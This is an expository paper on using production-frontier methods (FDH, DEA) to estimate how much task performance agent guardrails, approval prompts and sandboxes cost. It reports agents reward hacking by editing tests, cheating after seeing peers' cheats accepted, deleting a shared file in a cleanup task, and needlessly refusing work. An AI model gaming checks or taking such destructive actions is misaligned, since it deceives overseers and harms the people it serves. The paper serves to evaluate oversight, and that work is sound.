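# Estimating the safety-capability frontier of agent deployment configurations

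## What is being estimated, and why a before-and-after comparison misleads

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools: it runs commands, edits files and sends requests. Whoever deploys one has to decide how much freedom to give it, and usually gives up some useful work for some protection against harm. Frontier estimation is a branch of productivity economics that measures how far producers fall short of the best their peers achieve. Economists and operations researchers developed its methods for farms, schools, banks and hospitals. The proposal here is to apply them to agents, to estimate how much performance is lost in reaching a given level of safety.

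A company using a coding agent in its repository can let the agent run every command it proposes, have a person approve each command, or add a guardrail, an automated check that can block or hold a proposed action before it runs. According to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a study of guards for coding agents, the standard practice across agent frameworks is a compromise in which software classifies each proposed action and pauses only the risky ones for a human decision. Even with the same model, the agent will finish a different share of its tasks and do a different amount of damage under each arrangement.

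An agent's deployment configuration consists of the model, its scaffold (the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs its steps), its permissions and its oversight. An oversight mechanism is any part of the configuration meant to prevent or catch harmful actions, such as an approval prompt, a guardrail, a sandbox or human review. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) treats monitoring and access control as a second line of defence, meant to limit harm even if the model is misaligned and knowingly acts against its developer's intent. If such measures work, safety depends on the whole configuration, and a score for the model alone doesn't measure it.

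The amount of oversight is a poor measure of safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares two guards for the same coding agent, and the guard with more oversight has the worse outcome because human reviewers tire. In that analysis, safety peaks when fewer than all actions are sent to a human. The result comes from modelling on scored data, not an experiment with human reviewers, so it shows that more oversight could reduce safety but not by how much. Reviewers also disagree about which actions are risky. On 125 hand-labelled actions, their agreement was only moderate (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Safety therefore has to be measured by outcomes, such as the share of dangerous situations that end without harm, rather than by the number of checks.

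In the broad sense, an alignment tax, or safety tax, is the performance or resources given up to make an AI system safe rather than leaving it unrestricted. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's definition: how much more it costs to deploy an aligned system than a comparable system that is not aligned with human values. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts both lost capability and complexity of implementation.

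Evaluators commonly run an agent with and without a safeguard and subtract one score from the other. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) cites such a comparison for CaMeL, a defence that separates an agent's control flow from the data it handles so that attackers cannot extract information. The agent completes 77% of the tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark with CaMeL and 84% without it, which the paper interprets as a loss of utility of roughly seven points. Whether safety requires giving up those seven points depends on how well each of the two agents is built, which the subtraction does not measure.

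### Farrell's frontier

The economist Michael Farrell faced much the same difficulty in "The Measurement of Productive Efficiency" (1957). Most earlier econometric work had fitted production functions to average performance. According to *The Tale of Two Research Communities* (Førsund and Sarafoglou, 2003), Farrell's fundamental assumption was that producers may operate inefficiently. If some farms waste seed and labour, a curve through the middle of the data reflects both what the technology allows and what the farms waste, so Farrell wanted to estimate the edge of the data instead.

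*Nonparametric Models of Production* (Simar and Wilson, 2026) gives the modern formal version. The attainable set contains every pair (x, y) such that inputs x can produce outputs y. The production frontier is the efficient boundary of this set, made up of the points at which nobody could cut all inputs and raise all outputs by a common factor. A producer's technical inefficiency is its distance from the frontier along a chosen direction. Farrell measured along the line from the origin O to the observed producer P, which crosses the frontier at Q. He defined technical efficiency as OQ/OP, the inputs that best practice would need for the same output divided by the inputs the producer used, with the mix of inputs unchanged.

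A small example from Charnes and Cooper (1979), in *Auditing and Accounting for Program Efficiency and Management Efficiency in Not-for-Profit Entities*, shows the arithmetic. Three units each produce one unit of output from two inputs. They use the amounts (2, 2), (3, 2) and (4, 1). The unit at (3, 2) is plainly wasteful, since the unit at (2, 2) gets the same output with less of one input and no more of the other. To say how wasteful, join (2, 2) and (4, 1) with a straight line and shrink (3, 2) towards the origin until it touches the line. It does so at 6/7 of its original size, so its efficiency is 6/7. Equivalently, the inputs it had should have yielded 7/6 units of output. (The straight line presumes that mixtures of observed units are attainable, which is a further assumption and sometimes a doubtful one.)

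Farrell separated this technical measure from price efficiency, which concerns whether a producer chose the cheapest mix of inputs at current prices. A similar distinction is useful for agents, because whether a configuration could perform better at its current level of safety is a separate question from whether the company chose the right level.

The true frontier is harder to locate. An engineer can calculate the most heat that a quantity of fuel could release and rate a boiler against it. Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes (1978), in *Measuring the efficiency of decision making units*, point out that public programmes seldom permit such a calculation, so they rate each unit against other observed units instead. Agents present the same problem. No theory gives the number of repository tasks that a model could finish under a particular set of permissions, so a configuration has to be compared with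 the best that anyone has run. Farrell also used best observed practice as his standard, and Førsund, Kittelsen and Krivonozhko (2007), in *Farrell Revisited*, describe how he enclosed the best-practice units in a convex boundary made of straight pieces. Førsund and Sarafoglou call this the most pessimistic specification of the frontier, because it stays as close to the observations as it can. If the scores contain no luck and the assumptions about shape hold, the estimated frontier lies on or inside the true one, so a configuration's true shortfall is at least as large as its estimated one.

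### What the subtraction contains

Suppose model access, computing budget, and hours of human review are fixed. Let F(s) be the best task performance that any configuration can attain while being at least as safe as level s, and let F₀ be the best attainable with no safety requirement. The curve F is the safety-capability frontier. It can only stay level or fall as s rises, because every configuration that meets a strict requirement also meets a looser one. The frontier loss at safety level s is F₀ − F(s), the performance lost by moving along the frontier from its least restricted point to s. This loss can be zero but not negative.

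Real configurations fall short of the frontier. One with safety s scores F(s) − u, where u is its inefficiency: the performance it loses relative to the best configuration with the same safety and the same resources. This changes Farrell's direction of measurement, since safety and resources stay where they are and only performance moves, but Simar and Wilson describe distance functions that allow exactly this. The unguarded agent scores F₀ − u(unguarded) and the guarded one F(s) − u(guarded). Subtracting the second score from the first gives

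**naive difference = F₀ − F(s) + u(guarded) − u(unguarded)**

The before-and-after difference combines the frontier cost with an unrelated difference in build quality. It equals the frontier cost only when the two inefficiencies are equal. Using F₀ for the unguarded agent also assumes that its safety is low enough that requiring the same level would restrict nothing. Otherwise, the frontier value at the unguarded agent's own safety level replaces F₀, and the comparison concerns the frontier cost of moving between two levels of safety.

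The numbers in the following table are invented. Suppose the best unrestricted configuration finishes 80 of 100 tasks and the best one at the required safety level finishes 74, so the frontier cost is 6 in every row.

| Invented case | u(unguarded) | u(guarded) | Unguarded score | Guarded score | Naive difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds equally good | 4 | 4 | 76 | 70 | 6 |
| Guardrail added to an agent tuned without one | 2 | 11 | 78 | 63 | 15 |
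| Careful guarded build, stock baseline | 5 | 1 | 75 | 73 | 2 |
| Careful guarded build, neglected baseline | 12 | 3 | 68 | 71 | −3 |

An inefficiency of 11 can have an ordinary cause. For example, the guardrail might return a refusal with no explanation, and the agent might repeat the blocked command until it runs out of steps. A message naming the broken rule might recover most of the lost tasks without reducing safety. In the bottom row, requiring the safety level still loses six tasks, even though the company's new agent is safer and completes more tasks than its old one. The extra completed tasks came from something like rewritten instructions, which the unguarded agent could also have been given.

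A before-and-after comparison that keeps the scaffold constant and only switches the guardrail on is a controlled experiment, and any flaw that hurts both versions equally cancels out. The result is a sound estimate of what that guardrail does to that agent. It also estimates how much capability must be given up for safety only if the scaffold suits both conditions equally well, and there is little reason to expect that. For example, an agent whose instructions encourage long compound shell commands may do very well unrestricted but stall when a guardrail holds any command that contains a deletion.

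Results in *DreamGuard* (2026) show how large the discrepancy can be. The paper tests an undefended agent and seven guardrails on the same 100 cases, 48 unsafe and 52 benign. The undefended agent has a safety rate of 18.75% and a utility rate of 94.23%. Adding the SafePred guardrail raises safety to 41.67% and lowers utility to 67.31%, so a before-and-after comparison would suggest that this much safety requires giving up 27 points of utility. But the DreamGuard guardrail reaches 72.92% safety with 90.38% utility, only about 4 points below the undefended agent. Around 23 of SafePred's 27 points are therefore inefficiency relative to DreamGuard, if the guardrails use similar resources, which the two rates don't measure. SafePred and the other five competitors are all dominated configurations, meaning that for each one, another configuration is at least as good on every measured dimension and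 better on at least one. Three of those five have the same utility as DreamGuard but less safety, so they lose no utility compared with the best configuration that is at least as safe.

These figures deserve some caution because DreamGuard's developers ran the comparison themselves, and a 4-point difference in utility on 52 benign cases is just two tasks. The 23-point gap is twelve tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

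### Why averaging does not help

Averaging over many pairs of agents removes the effect of flaws in individual builds only if guarded and unguarded builds are equally inefficient on average. Otherwise, the mean difference converges to the mean capability loss at the frontier plus the gap between the two average inefficiencies. More data makes this estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

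Charnes and Cooper saw this problem in American schools. Program Follow Through was a large federal experiment that gave disadvantaged children special teaching from kindergarten to third grade, and evaluators wanted to know whether it beat ordinary schooling. Charnes and Cooper distinguished program efficiency, which is how high a program's frontier lies, from managerial efficiency, which is how close the program's schools come to that frontier. In their hypothetical example, program A's frontier is higher than program B's throughout, but many of A's schools are run badly. An analyst who fitted an ordinary regression to each program could then pick B, even though its frontier is lower.

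As a remedy, *Evaluating Program and Managerial Efficiency* estimates a separate frontier for each programme, using 49 Follow Through sites and 21 comparison sites. The inputs include the mother's education and the number of teachers, and the outputs are reading, mathematics and self-esteem scores. The paper then moves each site up to its own programme's frontier, to remove the estimated managerial waste, and compares the programmes. The adjusted comparison did not support the claim that Follow Through was superior. For agents, an oversight arrangement corresponds to a programme and each configuration built under it to a site, which makes this the nearest precedent for the identity above.

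Charnes and Cooper cautioned that predictions from the frontier are generally invalid unless some mechanism exists to bring units up to it, and the same condition applies here. A company that installs a guardrail as shipped and never tunes it should expect to lose performance through inefficiency, in addition to the loss measured along the frontier. The before-and-after difference may be the better forecast of that company's total loss, provided its agent resembles the one in the test. The frontier estimate measures how much performance a competent deployer must give up for safety, which is the figure needed to judge whether safety and performance really conflict.

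### What already exists for agents

Plots and tables of safety against utility are common in agent research. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (2025) compares commercial guardrails and concludes that stronger security often reduces usability. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measures how utility loss depends on how a system connects its agents and allocates their tools, and finds a limit to how much of that loss better system design can recover. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) traces security-utility curves by sweeping a safety threshold, with utility defined as the share of blocked actions that actually violate policy. Such a curve describes the settings of one enforcement engine. It matches the frontier only if no other engine, scaffold or set of permissions would do better at any of those settings. Utility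 would also have to be redefined to measure task performance instead of blocking precision.

Even the slope of the frontier is disputed. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* rejects the prevailing assumption that it slopes downward. The paper claims that safety and utility are not opposed over the range that matters in operation, though it grants that overly aggressive escalation does harm. Part of the disagreement is about the baseline, because the paper measures utility among agents that a regulated enterprise would be willing to deploy. This amounts to replacing F₀ with the frontier at some minimum acceptable level of safety. A frontier could fall steeply below that level and be nearly flat above it, in which case each view would be right about part of the curve.

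Research on language models also draws on frontier economics. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), an economic framework for evaluating language models, cites both Farrell and the 1977 paper by Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt on stochastic frontier analysis (SFA), a regression method that separates inefficiency from noise. Researchers have also compared language models by the resources they consume using data envelopment analysis (DEA), which extends Farrell's method with linear programming. There seems to be no comparable work on oversight configurations. A search of preprints from 2025 onwards, with one query for each method, found no study that applies DEA or SFA to them, but such a narrow search could easily miss work published elsewhere or under another name.

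## Choosing the configurations, resources and safety measures to compare

The definition of the safety-capability frontier, F(s), does not specify which configurations to compare, which resources to hold fixed, or what the safety and capability scores measure. Researchers have to decide these before collecting data, because a different choice can move a configuration on or off the frontier even if the agent stays the same.

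### Which configurations share a frontier

Economists put two farms on the same frontier if both have access to the same technology, so that either could in principle do what the other does. It is less obvious what counts as the same technology in software. Zhao, Li and Shirado (2026) faced this problem in *Model Capacity Frontier* when they simulated how a crowd leaves a university ceremony. They separate a simulation's architecture, which includes its language model, prompts and rules of interaction, from the settings that a modeller tunes within it. Each architecture has its own frontier, and every conclusion depends on how the modeller separated architecture from settings. For agents, the model and its tools would usually belong to the architecture, and the permissions, guardrail thresholds and approval rules to the settings.

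The choice of model matters most. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, includes a benchmark of reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. It measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The estimates are imprecise (for Claude Opus 5.5, at 4.1%, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but not by enough to explain a gap of 62 points.

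If a guardrail stopped half of Gemini 3.8 Flash's cheating, the rate would fall to 31.4%, still about 39 times that of GPT-6.2 Astra with no guardrail. The guardrail would have to stop nearly 99% of the cheating to match Astra's rate. If a study pooled the two models, most of the frontier would come from the better-behaved one, and a very good guardrail on the other would look like a failure. Pooling can also reverse the apparent effect of oversight. Companies have reason to put the most oversight on the models they trust least, so in pooled data heavy oversight may be associated with frequent harm even if it prevents harm in every model.

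A pooled frontier is still the right one for a company that can buy any model. A company that wants to know how much approval prompts would reduce the capability of the model it already runs needs a frontier for that model alone. With enough data, a study can estimate both, much as Charnes and Cooper drew a separate frontier for each school programme. The gap between a model's own frontier and the pooled one is then the loss from using that model, and a configuration's distance from its model's frontier is the loss from how it was built. "Model" should mean one dated version, since even closely related models differ. Gray Swan lists Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%.

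Agents that work alone and agents that work in teams should have separate frontiers. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents built on six models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. An agent's safety in a team therefore depends on its teammates as well as on its own oversight. Agents were also given a new problem with an empty shared record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. If a study let agents keep their memory between tasks, their safety scores would therefore depend on the order of the tasks, so the study should either clear the memory or treat it as part of the configuration.

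The mix of tasks can also affect which configuration ranks first. *AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five pairings of a model with a scaffold on three business-analysis jobs, with 58 questions in total. GPT 5.6 Sol in a scaffold called CoCo had the best average score, 0.819 out of 1. On the customer-support job, it came fourth with 0.787, while Claude Sonnet 5 in the same scaffold came first with 0.861. A study with more support work could therefore rank a different configuration first. The scaffold can also change a model's score. On the travel-advertising job, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.130 higher in CoCo than in Claude Code.

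Zhao and colleagues accept a range of settings only if the literature, theory or measurements independent of the final scores support it. For instance, their simulated pedestrians have a mean desired walking speed between 1.0 and 1.6 metres per second, so the simulation can't match the video by making people sprint. With agents, the similar risk is tuning the safeguard on the test itself. A permission list containing exactly the commands that the test tasks require would score very well but be useless for work that needs other commands. An approval rule that sends one reviewer 2,000 requests a day is also inadmissible, because nobody could operate it. Researchers should write down the limits on each setting before scoring anything, then check where the best configurations lie within those limits. If they all use the longest permitted running time, the agents might perform better with more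 time.

### Tokens, money, delay and human attention

A guardrail that calls a second language model to check every action may well improve safety, but it costs more to run than one made of a few fixed rules. A comparison of the two is fair only if the study counts the extra resources.

*Cost-of-pass*, the measure at the centre of the framework of the same name, combines money and success in one number. Suppose an attempt at a problem costs C on average and succeeds with probability R. If attempts are independent, the first correct answer takes 1/R attempts on average, so its expected cost is

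**cost-of-pass = C / R**

An agent that spends $2 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time has a cost-of-pass of $2.50. One that never succeeds has an infinite cost-of-pass. The frontier cost-of-pass for a problem is the lowest value among the available models and a human expert, whom the framework assumes to be nearly always right. This adapts an older idea from production economics of the least any producer must spend on inputs to make a required output. But a single dollar figure combines technical and price inefficiency, which Farrell measured separately.

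The formula suits a mathematics problem, where a wrong answer does no damage and someone can recognise the right one. An agent with access to a company's files can do damage when an attempt fails. Suppose every attempt carries a 1% chance of harm, and a second agent spends $0.50 per attempt but succeeds only 25% of the time. Its cost-of-pass is $2.00, lower than the first agent's $2.50. But it needs four attempts per success on average, where the first needs 1.25, so it causes 3.2 times as much harm per completed task. Even this calculation is generous to the second agent, because it treats attempts as independent, and a second attempt in a repository that the first one damaged is hardly independent. A study of safety should therefore measure cost, success and harm separately.

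Money is not the only way to add up computing. Kłeczek and colleagues score each configuration twice, once in dollars and once in what they call capability-adjusted token cost. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In the adjusted measure an output token counts five times as much as an input token, and a more capable model's tokens count for more. The multiplier for a model is

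**k = 10^((S − S₀)/400)**

where S is the model's rating on Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's preferences between answers, and S₀ is the rating of a reference model. Claude Sonnet 5 costs 40% as much per token as Claude Opus 4.8, but its multiplier is 93% as large. Sonnet therefore looks cheap in dollars and nearly as expensive as Opus in adjusted tokens.

The set of efficient configurations therefore depends on whether efficiency is measured in dollars or adjusted computing. Judging five configurations on each of three jobs and on their average gives 20 verdicts. In eight, the configuration is efficient by both measures, in nine by neither, and in three by only one. On the travel job, Sonnet in CoCo is efficient in dollars. GPT 5.6 Sol in the Codex scaffold scores higher there and uses 46% less adjusted computing, but costs $1.06 more per run, so it dominates Sonnet on computing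 but not on dollars. With only three runs per configuration, individual verdicts are unreliable. One configuration's cost on the e-commerce job averaged $23.94 with a standard deviation of $32.54. The paper also acknowledges that ratings based on preference are only a proxy for capability. It helps to record the raw token counts for each model, so that anyone can recalculate the cost of past runs when prices change.

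Kłeczek and colleagues leave out delay because it varies with server load and each provider's set-up. This makes sense when comparing models, but less so when comparing oversight, because waiting for a person to approve a command is part of how the configuration works. A study can log the time an agent spends waiting for a decision separately from its computing time, and leave out only the computing time.

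The comparison should list human review time separately from dollar cost. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating work keeps falling with the price of computing, while the cost of verifying it stays tied to human time, so the capacity to check becomes the scarce resource. Their argument is theoretical, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible for coding agents. If a configuration needs three minutes of review per task, review at $90 an hour costs $4.50 per task, which may be acceptable. But 1,000 tasks a day would require 50 hours of review, or more than six people working full-time. A company with two reviewers could not run this configuration at that volume however cheap tokens became, and a total in dollars would not show this.

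The minutes of human attention should count everything people do for the agent, including approving commands, answering its questions, reading the finished code and repairing what it broke. Otherwise a configuration without approval prompts appears to use no attention, even if its users spend the time they saved reading the agent's changes line by line. Because reviewers tire, test sessions should last as long as real shifts. Each additional resource weakens the estimate, so it's often better to cap a minor one, such as delay, than to add a dimension for it.

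### Performance on harmless tasks

Task completion is the natural measure of performance, but it should count only harmless tasks. Suppose a test contains 90 harmless tasks and 10 harmful ones. An unrestricted agent completes 72 of the harmless tasks and all 10 harmful ones, for a score of 82%. A guarded agent completes the same 72 and refuses the 10 harmful ones, for a score of 72%. The guardrail appears to reduce performance by ten points, even though the agent completes the same harmless tasks. If the study scores performance on the 90 harmless tasks alone, both agents get 80%, and the refusals count under safety.

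On a harmless task, a refusal is a failure, whatever reason the agent gives, but refusals can be hard to recognise. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, used a language model to identify refusals, then checked how the results would have differed with a simple keyword search. The keyword search would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For coding agents, a script can avoid this problem by checking the repository for the completed work after the run, without interpreting what the agent wrote about it.

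Cheating distorts performance in the other direction. Suppose an unrestricted agent passes the visible tests on 80 of 100 tasks, 12 of them by cheating, for example by editing the tests. A guarded agent passes 70, one of them by cheating. Without the cheating, the totals are 68 and 69, so the ten-task gap between the agents is due to cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable opportunities to cheat in a well-known set of terminal and coding tasks, so that software can identify cheating without relying on human inspection or a model's opinion. This method reveals only the shortcuts that someone thought to plant, so a careful study would also keep some tests hidden from the agent.

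### Choosing a safety measure

The share of dangerous actions caught is the number of dangerous actions that the oversight stops, divided by the number that the agent proposes. It is useful for comparing guardrails on the same recorded actions, but it is seriously flawed as a measure of a whole configuration because it doesn't reflect whether the agent proposes fewer dangerous actions in the first place. The rate of harmful outcomes, the share of tasks that end in harm, does reflect this, but it counts a lost log file the same as a deleted customer database. Severity-weighted harm weights each outcome by how bad it is.

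The figures below are invented. Three configurations each perform the same 1,000 tasks, and every dangerous action that gets through causes one harmful outcome in a separate task. The weights are 1 for a minor harm, 10 for a significant one and 100 for a severe one.

| Invented configuration | Dangerous actions proposed | Share caught | Minor / significant / severe harms | Rate of harmful outcomes | Weighted harm |
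|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict guardrail, reckless agent | 200 | 90% | 15 / 4 / 1 | 2.0% | 155 |
| Light guardrail, careful agent | 20 | 50% | 6 / 2 / 2 | 1.0% | 226 |
| Sandbox with few permissions | 100 | 70% | 29 / 1 / 0 | 3.0% | 39 |

Each configuration is the safest by one measure. The strict guardrail catches the largest share, and the careful agent causes the fewest harmful outcomes. The sandbox has by far the least weighted harm because it puts the important files out of reach, though it lets many small accidents happen. The weights are a judgement. If they were 1, 2 and 4, the totals would be 27, 18 and 31, and the careful agent would go from having the most weighted harm to having the least.

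*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, provides a severity scale. It sorts 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents into four main levels: negligible (no real damage), minor (recoverable loss), significant (real cost to recover) and severe (irreversible or critical harm). Severe cases make up 3.4%. The reports are unverified and a language model assigned the labels, so the scale is more useful than the percentages. Still, the percentages illustrate a problem with weighting outcomes by severity. With weights of 0, 1, 10 and 100, the severe cases account for about 62% of the weighted harm. A severity-weighted score therefore depends heavily on a few rare events, and one more or one fewer can change the ranking. A rate of harmful outcomes is steadier but ignores how severe they are, which is probably what a company cares about most. One compromise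 is to count only outcomes above a chosen level of severity, though this still counts a catastrophe the same as a much smaller harm above that level.

Harms also differ in kind. The Gemini models that trail in Gray Swan's cheating test are a case in point: Faisal reports that Google's newest models are among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. An average of the two tests would put a number on a model's safety while concealing which danger it is safe from. (Whether a study should treat harm as a by-product of the agent's work, as economists treat pollution, is a separate question that affects the estimator and not the definition.)

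Even with a measure chosen, the score depends on how the test is presented. In a preregistered study, Gringras ran 60,112 scored evaluations to see whether a model's safety score changes when the model is put in a scaffold. The study covers six models and four benchmarks, which test social bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. ReAct alternates reasoning with action, a multi-agent scaffold has several agents work on the question, and map-reduce splits the question into parts, hands them to separate model calls and combines the answers.

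Map-reduce lowered the safety score by 7.3 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1). The other two scaffolds lowered it by 0.8 points each, within the two-point margin that the study had set in advance as practically no difference. Much of map-reduce's effect seems to have come from changing the question. When it split up a multiple-choice item, the answer options usually got lost, so the separate calls treated the question as open-ended and a final call turned their responses into a choice. In a further experiment that changed only the format, models scored 4.8 points higher on the bias benchmark and 19.6 points higher on sycophancy when the options were missing. Because the two formats were also scored differently, Gringras attributes these gaps to measurement rather than to a change in the models' safety.

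Averages hid large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark, but a company could still see a large drop in the particular model it uses. A single composite score had a reliability of 0.251, where 1 is perfect, and the interval of 0 to 0.879 is too wide to support a decision to deploy.

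These benchmarks grade answers to questions, not actions taken with tools, so the effect sizes may not carry over to coding agents. Opus 4.6 was also the main model used to build the test software, though the map-reduce result holds without it. An analyst who plotted these scores on a frontier would treat the map-reduce configurations as less safe and might attribute the difference to inefficiency, when part of it came from questions that had lost their answer options. A study therefore needs to give every configuration the same tasks in the same form, use the same scorer, and test each configuration separately, because the bare model's score is a poor substitute.

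### A specification for a coding agent

Suppose a software company wants to know how much routine maintenance work it would lose by requiring its coding agent to be safer. It has two reviewers and one model under contract. Before the first run, it might write down the following.

| Choice | Specification for the imaginary study |
|---|---|
| Technology | One dated version of one model, working alone, with a shell, a file editor and a package installer; memory cleared after every task |
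| Settings that vary | Agent instructions, network and file permissions, type and threshold of guardrail, and which actions need human approval |
| Admissible settings | Anything two reviewers could operate on a normal working day; all tuning on separate practice tasks |
| Harmless tasks | 200 maintenance jobs from the company's closed tickets, in their original proportions |
| Trap tasks | 60 ordinary-looking jobs that offer an opportunity for harm, in a copy of the company's systems |
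| Resources | Dollars per task at one day's prices, with token counts kept; reviewer minutes per task, including final review and repairs |
| Delay | No more than 30 minutes of waiting for approval per task |
| Performance | Share of the 200 harmless tasks that pass hidden tests without cheating; a refusal is a failure |
| Main safety measure | Share of the 60 trap tasks that end without significant or severe harm |
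| Other safety measures | Share of dangerous actions caught; weighted harm with weights of 1, 10 and 100 |
| Scoring | One script inspects the final state of every run; people who do not know the configuration settle unclear cases |

A scenario from Gray Swan's tests, which Faisal describes, would make a good trap task. Someone asks the agent to free up space in a shared build cache, and the agent deletes a 9,100 MB file that another team is still using. The request is legitimate, so refusing it would be poor service, but the agent can carry it out in a harmful way. The company scores performance on the other 200 tasks, which contain no such traps, and uses the trap tasks only to measure safety.

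One row of the data might describe a configuration with a rule-based guardrail and human approval for risky commands. It completes 138 of the 200 harmless tasks, or 69%, at $1.90 and 2.4 reviewer minutes per task. In the trap tasks, the agent proposes 32 dangerous actions and the oversight stops 22 of them, or 69%. The remaining ten, each in a different task, cause four minor harms, five significant ones and one severe one, for a weighted harm of 154. Because minor harms do not count against the main measure, 54 of the 60 trap tasks end safely and the configuration enters the frontier at a safety level of 90%. If the company had decided to count every harm, the safety level would have been 83%.

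## Drawing the frontier from observed configurations

The company's first configuration completes 69% of its harmless tasks at a safety level of 90%. We can judge that result by comparing it with what other configurations achieve with at least as much safety and no more resources. Suppose the company tests three more, with these invented results.

| Invented configuration | Safety | Performance | Dollars per task | Reviewer minutes per task |
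|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules plus approval | 90% | 69% | 1.90 | 2.4 |
| Sandbox | 95% | 72% | 1.80 | 2.1 |
| Second-model guardrail | 95% | 76% | 2.60 | 2.0 |
| Light guardrail | 70% | 80% | 1.20 | 0.8 |

Two estimators can turn a table like this into a frontier. The free disposal hull (FDH) compares each configuration only with other observed configurations, while data envelopment analysis (DEA) also compares it with mixtures of them. Both treat the scores as free of random error.

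### The free disposal hull

FDH's main assumption, which economists call free disposability, is that it is always possible to do worse than an observed configuration. If the sandbox completes 72% of tasks for $1.80, then some configuration could complete 60% for $2.00, because a company can always waste money and fail tasks. Applying the same assumption to safety treats it as a good that a company may simply have less of. Treating harm as a by-product of the work requires a different assumption. Simar and Wilson count free disposability among the minimal conditions on an attainable set, along with the rule that producing any output requires some input.

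Write Sᵢ, Yᵢ and Rᵢ for the safety, performance and resources of configuration i. The FDH estimate of the frontier at safety level s and resources r is

**F(s, r) = the largest Yᵢ among configurations with Sᵢ ≥ s and Rᵢ ≤ r**

where Rᵢ ≤ r has to hold for every resource separately. To rate the company's first configuration, list everything that is at least 90% safe, costs no more than $1.90 and takes no more than 2.4 reviewer minutes. The second-model guardrail costs too much and the light guardrail is not safe enough, so only the sandbox and the configuration itself remain. The better of these completes 72% of tasks, and the estimated inefficiency is 72 − 69 = 3 points.

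On a plot of performance against safety, the FDH frontier is a staircase. It stays level until the required safety exceeds that of the best remaining configuration, then drops to the next best. FDH's weakness is its leniency, since a configuration with no eligible rival counts as efficient by default. The other three configurations in the table are all efficient for this reason. The light guardrail, for example, is the cheapest, so there is no configuration to compare it with.

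### Data envelopment analysis

DEA adds the assumption that the attainable set is convex, meaning that if two configurations are attainable, so is every point on the straight line between them. Farrell had already suggested a convex boundary, and Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes later expressed the calculation as a linear program, a problem of maximising a weighted sum subject to linear limits. To rate configuration o, the program looks for weights λ₁, …, λₙ that make the gain β as large as possible:

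| Condition | In words |
|---|---|
| Σ λᵢYᵢ ≥ Yₒ + β | The mixture performs at least β points better than configuration o |
| Σ λᵢSᵢ ≥ Sₒ | It is at least as safe |
| Σ λᵢRᵢₖ ≤ Rₒₖ for every resource k | It uses no more of any resource |
| Σ λᵢ = 1, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 | The weights are shares of one whole |

This is the directional form of DEA that Simar and Wilson give, with the direction set so that only performance changes. The largest β is the estimated inefficiency, in percentage points of performance. For the company's first configuration, the best mixture gives the sandbox a weight of 52.5%, the second-model guardrail 27.5% and the light guardrail 20%. This mixture is exactly 90% safe, costs exactly $1.90 and completes 74.7% of tasks. The estimated inefficiency is therefore 5.7 points, compared with 3 under FDH. The weights also identify the configurations that the company should study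 to improve its own.

FDH solves the same program but requires a single configuration to get all the weight. DEA allows every choice that FDH allows, as well as mixtures of configurations, so its frontier is never below the FDH frontier. DEA's estimates of inefficiency are therefore never lower than FDH's, and its frontier cost is never higher when both use the same best unrestricted performance F₀. An analyst who wants to show that safety reduces performance only slightly has a reason to prefer DEA, so it matters whether the mixtures are attainable.

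### When a mixture attains the average

A mixture of two agent configurations can be deployed in practice, whereas in many industries a mixture of two producers, such as 52.5% of one hospital and 47.5% of another, is only an abstraction. A dispatcher can send each incoming task to one configuration or the other at random, with probabilities equal to the weights. The expected share of tasks completed, the expected share that end safely, and the expected cost are then weighted averages of the two configurations' values.

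*RouterBench* (2024), a benchmark for systems that choose a language model for each query, uses this argument to join models on a plot of quality against cost. Choosing at random between two neighbouring points on the frontier can achieve any point on the line between them, depending on how often each is chosen. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) also requires the frontier of accuracy against cost to be convex when it compares agents. Both papers plot averages over tasks, for which the argument is sound.

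Allowing mixtures can change which configurations count as efficient. In *Which Model for Which Role?*, Xie, He and colleagues (2026) assigned different language models to the roles in an agent workflow, such as planning and solving, and measured the quality and cost of each full assignment. They call a point on the frontier supported if it has the highest quality after subtracting cost at some fixed rate. An undominated assignment can fail this test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three assignments cost $1, $2 and $3 per task and solve 60%, 65% and 80% of tasks. None dominates another, so all three are efficient under FDH. But an even mix of the cheapest and the most expensive also costs $2 per task and solves 70%, so the middle one is inefficient by 5 points under DEA.

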